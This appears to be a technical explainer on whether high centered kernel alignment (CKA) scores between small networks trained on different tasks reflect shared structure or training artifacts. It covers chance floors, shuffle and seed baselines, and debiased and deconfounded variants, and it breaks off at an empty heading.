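# Whether high representational similarity across tasks in small networks reflects shared structure or shared training artifacts

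## What does it mean for networks trained on different tasks to have similar representations?

A neural network's representations are the lists of numbers it computes from each input before producing an output. Researchers compare representations to find out whether separately trained networks organise their inputs in the same way. The comparison is easiest to control in small networks, which have up to a few million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and are trained from scratch on a narrow, usually synthetic task. A common measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores similarity from 0 to 1. A high score between networks trained on different tasks may mean that the tasks led them to the same structure, or it may come from something else the training runs had in common, such as similar inputs, the same token frequencies or the same loss.

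Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide a typical case in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*. They trained small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, which reads a sequence of symbols called tokens. The inputs were permutations, which are reorderings of the numbers from 1 to n. One network learned to count a permutation's descents, the places where an entry is larger than the next one. Another learned to count its fixed points, the entries that sit at their own position. The list [3, 1, 4, 2] has two descents and no fixed points. The two networks have the same vocabulary and four-block design, and differ only in what they learned to count.

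Similarity scores between networks trained on different tasks vary widely. Meng and colleagues trained each network on one property and measured an average CKA of 0.1375 for eight pairs of properties linked by a mathematical identity, and 0.0903 for the other 112 pairs. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained transformers on geometric questions about 5,075 cities, such as the distance between two of them. When each network learned two or three kinds of question, the average CKA between networks with no task in common settled near 0.85 in layers 4 to 6.

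### From two networks to two tables

Each token has an embedding, a learned vector that the network assigns to it before any processing. The token "3" has the same embedding in [3, 1, 4, 2] as in every other list. Later layers mix in the context. A hidden state is the vector the network computes at a given layer and position for a given input, so the hidden state for a 3 can differ between two lists.

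To compare two networks, a researcher chooses one kind of vector and collects it in a table for each network, with one row per item and one column per dimension. The items are tokens for embeddings, but for hidden states they can be whole inputs or single positions within sequences. Meng and colleagues used whole inputs, running the same 4,096 permutations through every network and reading the last layer just before the token that names the property. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), a study of language models and grammars, used single positions.

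Corresponding rows of the two tables must come from the same input, because CKA compares how two inputs lie relative to each other in one network with how the same two inputs lie in the other. The columns need not match, or even be equal in number.

The measured similarity between two networks depends on which inputs we choose to treat as the same. A recoil of a permutation is defined as a descent of its inverse, so the number of descents of a permutation equals the number of recoils of its inverse. Meng and colleagues therefore gave a permutation to the descents network and its inverse to the recoils network, and did the equivalent for seven other related pairs of properties. For all eight pairs, CKA between the same networks was higher with these matched inputs than with either identical inputs or a wrong transformation.

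### The score

Let the two tables be X and Y, with n rows each. The first step is to center each table by subtracting each column's mean, so that the average row is at the origin. The second is to compute the Gram matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which contain the inner products between all pairs of rows in each table. An inner product is positive when two vectors point in similar directions, zero when they are perpendicular and negative when they point in opposing directions. The Gram matrix therefore describes how the inputs lie relative to one another, without the coordinates in which the network expresses them. This is useful because there is no reason to expect neuron 12 of one network to correspond to neuron 12 of another that started from different random weights.

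Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought CKA into the study of neural networks from the literature on kernel methods. Its usual, linear version is the cosine similarity between the two centered Gram matrices:

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding up the products. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score cannot fall below 0, because the numerator in the second form is a sum of squares, and it cannot exceed 1, because it is a cosine. It is 1 when the two Gram matrices are proportional and 0 when every column of X is uncorrelated with every column of Y. Networks that have learned nothing in common still usually score above 0, especially when there are few inputs and the layers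 are wide.

Rotating a representation or reordering its neurons does not change the score, because every inner product stays the same. Multiplying the whole table by one number does not change it either, because the numerator and denominator change by the same factor. Stretching some directions more than others does change the score.

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity index should not ignore every invertible linear map. They prove that such an index gives the same value for all full-rank representations with at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. For example, it could not distinguish between full-rank 128-dimensional embeddings of a 100-token vocabulary. They also tested similarity indices on ten-layer image classifiers by matching each layer of one network to the most similar layer in another that had started from different weights. With linear CKA, the match was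 the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 15.1% for the best variant of canonical correlation analysis, an older method.

### Eight tokens, worked in full

For example, two networks could share a vocabulary of eight tokens, one for each combination of three yes-or-no properties coded +1 and −1. Both networks store property 1 with amplitude √3. Network A also stores property 2 with amplitude 1, while Network B stores property 3 with that amplitude.

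| Token | Property 1 | Property 2 | Property 3 | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | (√3, 1) | (√3, 1) |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | (√3, 1) | (√3, −1) |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | +1 | (√3, −1) | (√3, 1) |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | −1 | (√3, −1) | (√3, −1) |
| 5 | −1 | +1 | +1 | (−√3, 1) | (−√3, 1) |
| 6 | −1 | +1 | −1 | (−√3, 1) | (−√3, −1) |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | +1 | (−√3, −1) | (−√3, 1) |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −1 | (−√3, −1) | (−√3, −1) |

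Each property is +1 for four tokens and −1 for the other four, so the columns already have mean zero. Any two different properties agree on four tokens and disagree on four, so they are uncorrelated. In each network, property 1 has variance 3 and the other property has variance 1, so property 1 accounts for 75% of the variance. The networks have nothing in common in the remaining 25%. For example, tokens 1 and 2 are at the same point in network A but at different points in network B.

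To compute the score, we start with XᵀY, which holds the inner products between the columns of A and the columns of B. The first column of each is √3 times property 1, so their inner product is 8 × 3 = 24. The other three entries are inner products of different properties and are zero, so ‖XᵀY‖² = 24² = 576. XᵀX has 24 and 8 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so ‖XᵀX‖ = √(576 + 64) = √640, and ‖YᵀY‖ is the same.

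CKA = 576 / 640 = 9/10

The two networks share three quarters of their variance and score 0.9. The gap arises because variances enter the score squared. If the common property has variance a and each network's private property has variance b, the factor of 8 cancels and

CKA = a² / (a² + b²)

Here a and b are variances, the squares of the amplitudes, so the example has a = 3 and b = 1.

| Share of variance in the common property | CKA |
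|---|---|
| 25% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.69 |
| 75% | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.99 |

Real networks have many more than two directions, which tends to make the effect stronger. If each network spreads its private variance b evenly over k directions, all uncorrelated with the other network's, the formula becomes a² / (a² + b²/k). With ten private directions, a shared property that accounts for half of the variance produces a score of 0.91.

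Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derived the same dependence for general data. They replaced one of a dataset's principal components (the uncorrelated directions of variation, ordered by variance) with noise of equal variance, and showed that CKA falls by roughly that component's share of the summed squared variances. Network B is network A with its second component, whose share is 1/10, replaced in this way. *Geometric Stability* (2026) reports that deleting the leading component from a synthetic representation cut its CKA with the original from 1.0 to 0.27, while small perturbations outside the directions that hold 90% of the variance left the score above 0.999. Similarly, deleting property 1 from network A would reduce its CKA with the intact network to 1/√10, or about 0.32.

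Two representations can have a high similarity score even when one lacks some of the information a task needs. Cloos and colleagues adjusted random noise until its CKA score with recordings from the frontal eye field of monkeys was close to 1. A decoder still read the monkeys' task context less accurately from the adjusted noise than from the recordings. The score at which task information appeared also varied between datasets, so they found no fixed threshold for a good score.

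Unequal stretching can also lower the score between networks that encode the same information. Suppose a third network stores properties 1 and 2 with network A's amplitudes exchanged, so that property 1 has amplitude 1 and property 2 has amplitude √3. A linear map turns either network's representation into the other's exactly, yet their CKA is 6/10, well below the 9/10 between A and B, which encode different information. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that the score can get arbitrarily close to 0 in such cases. They build two networks that compute the same function from the same two features, but one has M copies of the first feature and the other has M copies of the second. Their score is 2M / (M² + 1), which is 0.6 for M = 3 and about 0.2 for M = 10, and approaches 0 as M grows.

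### Two readings of the same score

The example has not yet specified what property 1 is, and the reason the networks are similar depends on it. Suppose network A has to report whether properties 1 and 2 agree, and network B whether properties 1 and 3 agree. Both tasks require property 1, so the networks are similar because their tasks overlap. Now suppose instead that network A only has to report property 2 and network B only property 3, while property 1 marks the four tokens that occurred most often in both sets of training data. Both networks have then separated the frequent tokens from the rare ones, even though neither task requires it.

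In the first case, the similarity reflects shared structure, meaning that it exists because the tasks depend on the same properties of the inputs. In the second, it is a training artifact, meaning that it comes from something common to the training runs that neither task's input-output rule requires. Each network's table is the same in both cases, so CKA is 9/10 in both, and any other similarity measure computed from the tables would also give the same result in both. Evidence to distinguish the cases has to come from the tasks and the training data, because that is where the cases differ.

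*Unraveling Syntax* notes that CKA does not identify the features that two networks share. A researcher can examine the tables directly to find out which property dominates, but in a real dataset that property may be useful for both tasks and also coincide with token frequency. Small numbers, for example, may be both more common than large ones and easier to add, so finding that both networks separate small numbers from large ones would not show why they do.

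Even when both tasks need the property that the networks share, a high similarity score may not mean that the tasks overlap much. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network on vectors of 32 binary inputs to report two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network reported both perfectly on unseen inputs, yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the first two principal components separated the inputs by the easy feature alone. The gap narrowed but did not close when the network was trained on the hard feature first. Two networks that share an easy feature and differ in a hard one could therefore score close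 to 1. That would be shared structure by the definition above, but the score would mostly reflect how easy the shared feature was to learn and would be a poor measure of how much the two tasks overlap.

Similarity could also come from structure in the data that neither task needs. For example, the eight tokens might fall into two natural groups that appear in different contexts, though neither network has to tell the groups apart. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites recent evidence that similarity between separately trained networks may originate in the structure of their data. It is less clear whether networks retain structure they do not need. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) describes a disagreement over whether training suppresses task-irrelevant information or merely ignores it. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe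 (2025) show that a two-layer linear network can solve its task perfectly either way. Its first layer can pass irrelevant input directions to the hidden layer for the second layer to cancel, or it can drop them, as the solutions with the smallest weights do.

Similarity that comes from the shared input data is an artifact under the definitions given here, because neither task's input-output rule requires it. The networks have learned something true about their inputs, but any two tasks on the same data could produce the same similarity, so it is not evidence that these two tasks are related. A researcher studying what networks learn from data regardless of task would reasonably classify it as shared structure instead.

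### Same geometry, same algorithm, same behaviour

Universality is the claim that separately trained networks arrive at the same representations or the same algorithm. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) notes that studies differ drastically in the scope of the claim and in what they count as equivalence between networks. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish a strong form, in which all similarly trained networks contain the same features and circuits, from a weak form, in which they follow common principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, instead defines the weak form as convergence of algorithms and the strong form as convergence of the representations themselves.

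Two networks can be similar in behaviour, geometry or algorithm. They have the same behaviour if they give the same output for every input. They have the same geometry if their representations of the inputs are arranged in the same way relative to one another, which is what CKA measures. They have the same algorithm if they reach their outputs by the same steps. Networks trained on different tasks should not behave alike, so universality across tasks can only concern geometry and algorithm.

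Braun and colleagues prove that, in two-layer linear networks, the function a network computes and the geometry of its hidden states can each change without the other. Such a network multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ to obtain the hidden state and then by W₂ to obtain the output. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the output exactly the same but generally changes the Gram matrix of the hidden states, unless Q is a rotation or reflection. They could even arrange one network's hidden states in the outline of an elephant without affecting its outputs. Changing W₂ alone gives the network a new function but leaves its hidden geometry the same. They also reshaped the hidden states of a nonlinear network in a similar way. That network had 1,024 hidden neurons and was trained to recognise handwritten digits, and it kept every predicted label on the training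 set.

In the theory, geometry does carry information about the task for the linear networks that lose the least accuracy when random noise disturbs their weights, because the training data fully determine their Gram matrix. Selecting networks for robustness to input noise or for good performance on new data does not guarantee this.

Networks can also share an algorithm but differ in geometry. Chughtai and colleagues analyzed small networks that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. They found that all the networks used the same general algorithm, but the specific matrices used to carry it out varied with the random initialization.

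## How high would the score be if the networks had learned nothing in common?

Two networks that have learned nothing in common can score anywhere from nearly 0 to nearly 1, depending mainly on the number of inputs compared and the number of dimensions in the representations. For example, unrelated embeddings of 113 tokens in 128 dimensions would score about 0.53. A measured similarity is informative only relative to the score that unrelated networks would get.

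The simplest baseline is the score expected if the two tables held unrelated numbers. Untrained networks may score higher, because they process the same inputs and often have the same architecture. Networks that failed to learn a task may have even more in common, because they were also trained on the same data.

### Why unrelated tables score above zero

Suppose two tables X and Y each have n rows, one per input, and d columns, with every entry drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The columns of X are unrelated to those of Y, but with a limited number of rows, the measured covariance between a column of X and a column of Y is usually slightly above or below 0. The square of this covariance averages 1/(n − 1).

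The numerator of CKA sums these squares over all d² pairs of columns, so positive and negative covariances do not cancel. The expected value of this sum, called the cross-covariance energy, is d²/(n − 1). *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves this result for tables of any two widths, with the product of the widths in place of d².

The denominator contains the same kind of sum for each table compared with itself. The d diagonal entries are the variances of the columns, and their squares average 1 + 2/(n − 1). The other d(d − 1) entries have squares that average 1/(n − 1), as before. Together they come to d(n + d)/(n − 1). Dividing the first total by the second gives the approximate floor:

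CKA ≈ d² / (d(n + d)) = d / (n + d)

This is close to d/n when there are many more inputs than dimensions. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote the same approximation from the statistics literature, but with n + 1 in place of n.

A common task for small networks is addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The vocabulary has one token for each number from 0 to 112. If the embeddings have 128 dimensions, the floor is 128/241, or about 0.53. Other sizes produce very different floors:

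| Number of inputs | Width 32 | Width 128 | Width 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 4,096 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 12,769 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

A researcher who compares embeddings cannot lower the floor by adding more inputs, because the vocabulary has only 113 tokens. For hidden states, running all 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums through both networks lowers the floor for a 128-dimensional layer to about 0.01.

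The formula assumes that all dimensions vary equally and independently. Trained networks often have most of their variance in a few directions, and then the floor is lower. The relevant width is the participation ratio, which Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, use as a measure of intrinsic dimensionality. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, it is

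γ = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

γ equals d when all d variances are the same and approaches 1 when one direction has nearly all the variance. For two normally distributed tables with the same variances, γ replaces d in the formula. If 128-dimensional embeddings have all their variance in ten equal directions, the floor for 113 tokens is 10/123, or about 0.08. The floor of 0.53 is therefore a good estimate for freshly initialized embeddings but may be far too high for trained ones.

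Few inputs also inflate the score of networks that do have something in common. Suppose each entry of X and the corresponding entry of Y share a fraction ρ of their variance. With unlimited inputs their CKA would be ρ². With n inputs and a floor of f = d/(n + d), it is approximately

CKA ≈ f + (1 − f)ρ²

With 113 tokens and 128 dimensions, a true similarity of 0.25 gives a score of 0.65. Gröger and colleagues prove that if the number of inputs stays fixed, the score approaches 1 as the width grows, whatever the value of ρ. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA between image classifiers approached 1 as the layers widened. Wider networks may learn more similar representations, but width alone can account for part of such a rise.

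### Debiased CKA

Two unrelated networks would still have a CKA score above zero because both of their Gram matrices have a large diagonal, which raises the score. Each diagonal entry is an input's inner product with itself, which cannot be negative. For random 128-dimensional embeddings, the diagonal entries are around 128, while the others are typically around 11 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative.

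Debiased CKA leaves the diagonal out. Let K and L be the two Gram matrices before centering, with their diagonal entries set to zero. The numerator of the score becomes

H(K, L) = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + S(K)S(L) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − (2 / (n − 2)) Σ rᵢsᵢ

Here S is the sum of all entries of a matrix, and rᵢ and sᵢ are the sums of row i in K and in L. The last two terms center the matrices without reintroducing the diagonal entries. The debiased score is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) · H(L, L)). It averages about 0 for unrelated tables, so it can be slightly negative.

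Murphy and colleagues compared a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random tables with 10 to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed near 0. They then compared image classifiers with brain scans of people looking at the same 720 images. Shuffling the images in the brain data barely lowered ordinary CKA, so most of the apparent similarity did not depend on which image a person saw. Debiased CKA was about 0 when the images were shuffled and slightly positive when they were in the correct order, mainly in early visual areas.

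In the eight-token example from the previous section, debiasing lowers the score only from 0.90 to 0.87, because both networks separate the same two groups of tokens.

Debiased CKA is still biased, because each H is correct on average but the ratio of these estimates is not. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that CKA has no unbiased estimator and studies a distance that does have one. The square of this distance is H(K, K) + H(L, L) − 2H(K, L), with each matrix divided by its network's width. Unlike CKA, the distance changes when one network's representations are multiplied by a constant.

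Chun and colleagues show that debiased CKA can also be too low when a researcher records only some of the neurons. If the researcher records Q neurons of equal variance from each network, and both full representations have intrinsic dimensionality γ, the debiased score is roughly the true similarity divided by 1 + (γ − 1)/Q. With 200 recorded neurons and a dimensionality of 300, two perfectly aligned representations would score about 0.40. This is a serious problem for brain recordings. It matters less for small networks, where the researcher can read every neuron, unless the aim is to estimate what a much wider network would do.

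The correction also has a problem specific to embeddings. It treats the inputs as a random sample from a larger population, but the 113 tokens of a vocabulary are the whole population, so it is less clear what the debiased score estimates. A shuffle test avoids this problem because it uses only the rows at hand.

### The row-shuffle test

Gröger and colleagues measure this baseline directly by keeping one table fixed, shuffling the rows of the other and computing the score again. Shuffling pairs each input in one network with a random input in the other, but leaves each network's own geometry unchanged, including its width and the distribution of its variance. The new score therefore measures how similar the two tables are when their rows are matched at random.

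They repeat this K times, with K of at least 200, and compute a p-value:

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1)

They also compute a critical value τ. For a 5% significance level and 200 shuffles, τ is the 191st lowest of the 201 scores, counting the real one. The calibrated score is

(CKA − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if the real score is below τ. A perfect score of 1 stays at 1. If τ were equal to the average shuffled score f, this would exactly undo the inflation formula above and recover ρ². Since τ is somewhat higher than f, the calibrated score is slightly conservative. In experiments with synthetic data it closely matched debiased CKA, and false positives stayed at or below the intended 5%. The method also works for similarity measures that have no debiased version.

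The eight-token example is small enough to check all 40,320 possible orderings. The average shuffled score is the product of the two Gram matrices' diagonal sums, divided by n − 1 and by the usual denominator. Each diagonal sum is 8 × 4 = 32, so the average is

(32 × 32 / 7) / 640 ≈ 0.23

A shuffled score reaches 0.9 only if the two groups defined by property 1 in network B match the two groups in network A. The groups can match in either order, so 2 × 4! × 4! = 1,152 of the 8! = 40,320 possible orderings qualify, which gives a p-value of about 0.029. The critical value at the 5% level is 0.40, so the calibrated score is (0.90 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or about 0.83.

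So the similarity between the two networks is unlikely to be due to chance. But neither the score nor its p-value depends on whether the tasks require property 1, so a significant result does not rule out a training artifact.

The p-value is only valid if the rows are interchangeable when the networks are unrelated. They aren't interchangeable if, for example, they are positions within sequences, because positions in the same sequence resemble each other. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling in a way that preserves such groups. Here that could mean shuffling whole sequences and keeping the positions inside each one in order.

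Xiong and colleagues agree that an empirical zero point has helped to address overconfident claims about similarity, but they object that it does not correct the bias from sampling only some inputs and neurons. This bias mainly affects how a researcher interprets the size of a calibrated score. The p-value remains valid for testing whether the tables are related at all.

### Picking the best pair of layers

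Researchers often do not know which layers of two networks should correspond, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. This further raises the score expected by chance. Two four-layer networks have 16 pairs of layers between them. If the pairs were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 56%. Layers in the same network are usually correlated, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

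Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum score for unrelated networks exceeds the average by at most a constant times σ√(log M), where M is the number of layer pairs and σ describes how much the chance scores vary. In their simulations of networks whose layers were independent random tables, the highest score increased with the number of layers. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum did not correct for this. They instead apply the same shuffle to every layer of one network, record the highest score across all pairs, and repeat, then compare the real maximum with these shuffled maxima.

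They applied this method to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that large models converge on a common representation of the world as they improve, even when some process images and others text. They used 1,024 images with matching text and 204 pairs of vision and language models, with widths from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs. Calibration reduced the correlation between a language model's capability and its linear CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. For debiased CKA, the correlation fell from 0.65 to about 0. Debiasing corrects for width but not for choosing the best layers, which may explain why debiased CKA still showed a trend before calibration.

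Calibration affected measures of local similarity much less. One of them, mutual nearest neighbours, lists the ten inputs closest to each input in each model and computes the share that the two lists have in common. Its correlation with capability was 0.85 before calibration and 0.84 after. With k neighbours and n inputs, the chance level is k/(n − 1) regardless of width, or about 1% for ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models become more similar in which inputs are neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

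Their result concerns the trend with scale and does not mean that the global similarity was all chance. All 204 pairs were still significantly more similar than shuffled data on both global and local measures. For small networks, a neighbour measure has a much lower floor than CKA when inputs are scarce. With 113 tokens and ten neighbours, its floor is 9%, compared with up to 53% for CKA on 128-dimensional embeddings.

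### Networks that have not learned the task

Scoring higher than a shuffled table is weak evidence that two networks learned something in common, because even networks with random weights may have similar representations simply from receiving the same inputs. Comparing untrained networks measures this similarity, along with any that comes from a common architecture.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, measured similarity among trained and untrained versions of 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, far larger than the small networks considered here. They ran 800 reasoning problems through each model and compared the hidden states at the last input token. The average CKA was 0.864 for the untrained versions and 0.612 for the trained ones. They conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their architecture and that training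 makes the models less alike.

The CKA scores alone are weak evidence for this, because Usama and Chang used the ordinary version with far more dimensions than inputs. Models with 7 billion parameters typically have hidden states of about 4,000 dimensions. For 800 inputs, the formula d/(n + d) gives a floor of about 0.83, close to the score of the untrained models. Trained models can score lower just because their variance lies in fewer directions, which lowers the floor. The weakness is even clearer in the score of 0.912 they report for the five problems that every trained model solved, since unrelated tables of this width would score above 0.99 with five inputs.

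Their nearest-neighbour results are more convincing. The untrained models shared 59% of their nearest neighbours and the trained models shared 44%, while chance would produce about 1% or less. Untrained models therefore organize inputs in similar ways, and in this experiment training reduced the similarity. A high score between trained networks is evidence of learning only if it exceeds the score of the same networks before training.

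The baseline should also come from the same layers as the trained models' score, because an average over the whole network would hide large differences between layers. In the trained models, CKA averaged 0.875 before the layer where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be correct, and 0.274 after it.

Kornblith and colleagues found that image classifiers trained on two different datasets had similar representations, which differed from those of untrained networks. The comparison with untrained networks shows that training changed the representations in partly similar ways, but not whether either task required those similarities.

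Networks that fail to learn can help answer this question because they have gone through training without finding the rule. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* (2026) compares two-layer transformers with LSTMs and GRUs, two kinds of recurrent network, which read a sequence one token at a time. The networks trained on five synthetic tasks involving modular arithmetic, formal languages and the retrieval of stored associations, with eight random seeds. CKA between architectures remained moderate even when all the networks performed near chance.

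None of these networks had solved the task, so a common solution cannot explain their similarity. The study suggests shared heuristics or the structure of the dataset as explanations instead. For example, the networks might all learn which answers are most common without learning how to compute the correct one. This kind of training artifact could also appear between networks trained on different tasks.

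A network with accuracy near chance may still have learned part of a solution that does not yet affect its answers. The study's linear probes, simple models trained to read a property off a representation, can be used to look for such partial learning. Failed networks are therefore best used alongside untrained ones. If failed networks are more similar than untrained ones, training has added similarity without producing a working solution.

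### Shared starting weights and the seed baseline

Two networks can also be similar because they started from the same random weights. Researchers often fix the random seed so that others can repeat an experiment. If they use the same seed and architecture for every task, the networks begin with identical weights, so CKA is exactly 1 before training. Some of that similarity may remain after training.

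Suppose two networks learn completely unrelated things, but their identical starting embeddings still make up 90% of the final variance. If the starting values and the changes are both spread evenly over all 128 dimensions, the inflation formula gives an expected score for 113 tokens of 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.9², or 0.91. With different starting weights, the expected score would be 0.53. The row-shuffle test would not reveal this inflation, because each token starts with the same vector in both networks and shuffling breaks that match.

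Sharing a random seed raises similarity less when training changes the embeddings a lot, especially if the changes lie in a few directions, because a few strong learned directions can outweigh random starting values spread over many weak ones. The effect is largest for networks whose weights barely change during training, and for tokens that rarely appear in training and so receive few updates. Using a different seed for each network removes this source of similarity and takes almost no extra work.

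Different seeds also provide a seed baseline, which is the score between networks trained on the same task from different starting weights. This baseline is a reasonable upper limit for the score between networks trained on different tasks. Suppose the floor is 0.53 and networks trained on different tasks score 0.65. If the seed baseline is 0.70, the score is about 70% of the way from the floor to the baseline, and changing the task makes little more difference than changing the seed. If the seed baseline is 0.95, the score is less than 30% of the way.

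Networks trained on different tasks from the same starting weights could score above the seed baseline, which would be a strong sign that the similarity comes from the starting weights. The baseline can also be low even when every network uses the same general algorithm, as in the group-arithmetic networks that Chughtai and colleagues studied.

The cross-architecture study took its baselines from networks with the same architecture but different seeds. It also reports a normalized convergence index. On a task with nested brackets of two types, the index was 0.90 between the two recurrent architectures but only 0.55 to 0.68 between transformers and recurrent networks. The transformers also performed substantially worse under the study's training procedure, so some of this gap may reflect how well each network had learned the task rather than how it solved it.

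The baseline can change along with the score it is compared with. In Park's experiments with city coordinates, CKA between networks with no task in common rose sharply when each network learned two tasks instead of one. CKA between networks trained on the same tasks from different seeds also rose. Training on several tasks made the representations more reproducible in general, so the rise across tasks does not by itself show that the networks' tasks had more in common.

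## Can similar inputs or shared positions produce a high score?

Similar inputs and shared positions can each produce a high score, even between networks with random weights. A network tends to keep similar inputs close together in its early layers, so two networks that receive the same inputs have similar representations there. In models that read sequences, hidden states also depend on their position, so two networks can score highly because both separate early positions from late ones. An ordinary row-shuffle test does not rule out either explanation.

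### Why similar inputs stay close together

A network's first layer typically multiplies each input by a matrix of weights. If the weights are random, the inner product between two outputs is on average proportional to the inner product between the two inputs. The layer's Gram matrix is therefore a noisy copy of the inputs' Gram matrix, and two random layers produce two noisy copies of the same matrix. For linear layers of width d with independent, normally distributed weights, the score between them is approximately

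CKA ≈ d / (d + γ + 1)

Here γ is the participation ratio of the inputs, the effective number of directions in which they vary. If γ is about 10, two random layers of width 128 score about 0.92. Adding more inputs lowers the baseline score for unrelated tables but not the score for these random layers.

Nonlinear layers distort the distances between inputs, and the distortion builds up with depth. Training can also replace these distances with ones that depend on the task. Similar inputs therefore usually raise the score most in the first few layers.

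Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, showed that similar inputs can produce a high score in image classifiers called ResNets. They made two random networks by adding different random noise to every weight of a trained one, then compared the first layers on 20 images. The two random networks had a CKA score of 0.99. The original network and a version trained further on similar images scored only 0.95, although they should have had more in common. After Cui and colleagues removed the similarity already present in the inputs, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

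With only 20 images, chance may have inflated all four scores. But the correction reversed the order of the two pairs, which chance inflation alone would not obviously explain.

### Regressing out input similarity

The corrected score is called deconfounded CKA. Its calculation starts with the Gram matrix of the inputs, K⁰, and the Gram matrix of one network's representations, K, both from centered tables. A regression then finds the multiple of K⁰ that best predicts the entries of K:

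α = ⟨K⁰, K⟩ / ⟨K⁰, K⁰⟩

Subtracting the prediction leaves K − αK⁰, the part of the network's geometry that input similarity does not explain. Each network has its own α.

The subtraction may not leave a valid Gram matrix. The eigenvalues of a Gram matrix are proportional to the variances along its principal components, so they cannot be negative. The subtraction produces a negative eigenvalue in any direction where it removes more variance than the network had. Cui and colleagues set the negative eigenvalues to zero, rebuild the matrix from the others and rescale it. They then compute ordinary CKA between the two corrected matrices.

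In the eight-token example, networks A and B share property 1 and score 0.90. If the inputs contain only property 1, the regression removes it completely. Network A is left with property 2 and network B with property 3, so the score falls to 0. The result is very different if the inputs contain all three properties:

| Inputs | Deconfounded CKA |
|---|---|
| Property 1 only | 0.00 |
| All three, property 1 with 4 times the variance of each other one | 0.14 |
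| All three, property 1 with 3 times the variance | 0.90 |
| All three, property 1 with 2 times the variance | 1.00 |

In the last row, α is 7/6. The subtraction lowers network A's variance for property 1 from 3 to 2/3, for property 2 from 1 to −1/6, and for property 3 from 0 to −7/6. The repair sets both negative values to zero, which leaves only property 1. The same happens to network B, so the two networks now look identical. The correction was supposed to remove property 1, but it left some of it and removed every difference between the networks.

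This happens because a single coefficient has to fit every property of the inputs. A researcher who suspects one property can remove it more directly by subtracting the average of all representations with the same value of that property from each representation. In the example, this gives a score of 0 in all four rows.

The repair also keeps the average score for unrelated networks above 0, because two matrices without negative eigenvalues cannot have a negative inner product. The random ResNets' score of 0.43 is therefore not evidence that they had anything left in common. A deconfounded score needs its own baseline, for example from untrained networks.

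The regression assumes that representation similarity depends linearly on input similarity. Cui and colleagues tested this on one trained ResNet by adding higher powers of input similarity to the regression. The fit barely improved, though slightly more in deep layers.

They also compared a ResNet trained on one image dataset with 50 trained on another, and counted how many of these pairs were significantly more similar than random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, deconfounded CKA detected all 50 pairs. Ordinary CKA detected 0% or 28% of them, depending on how they made the random networks. From the fifth block onwards, neither measure detected more than 4%.

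The networks' deeper features may have been different, since the two datasets contain different kinds of images. Or a regression may no longer be able to subtract the effect of the inputs after several nonlinear layers. Cui and colleagues tried regressing out the previous layer instead of the inputs. In the fifth block, this raised detection to 78% against one kind of random network but left it at zero against the other. In the fourth block, it made detection worse against one of the two kinds. Regressing out the previous layer also discards whatever the network had computed in earlier layers.

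Input features that occur together can also produce a high score. If every red object in a dataset is round, a network that uses colour and a network that uses shape will group the objects the same way. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, describes an experiment with synthetic images that produced the same representations as the originals in one network, but in which the same features no longer occurred together. CKA between that network and a second one dropped drastically. This test is easier with synthetic tasks, because the researcher can generate inputs in which the features vary independently.

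### Input similarity for tokens and sequences

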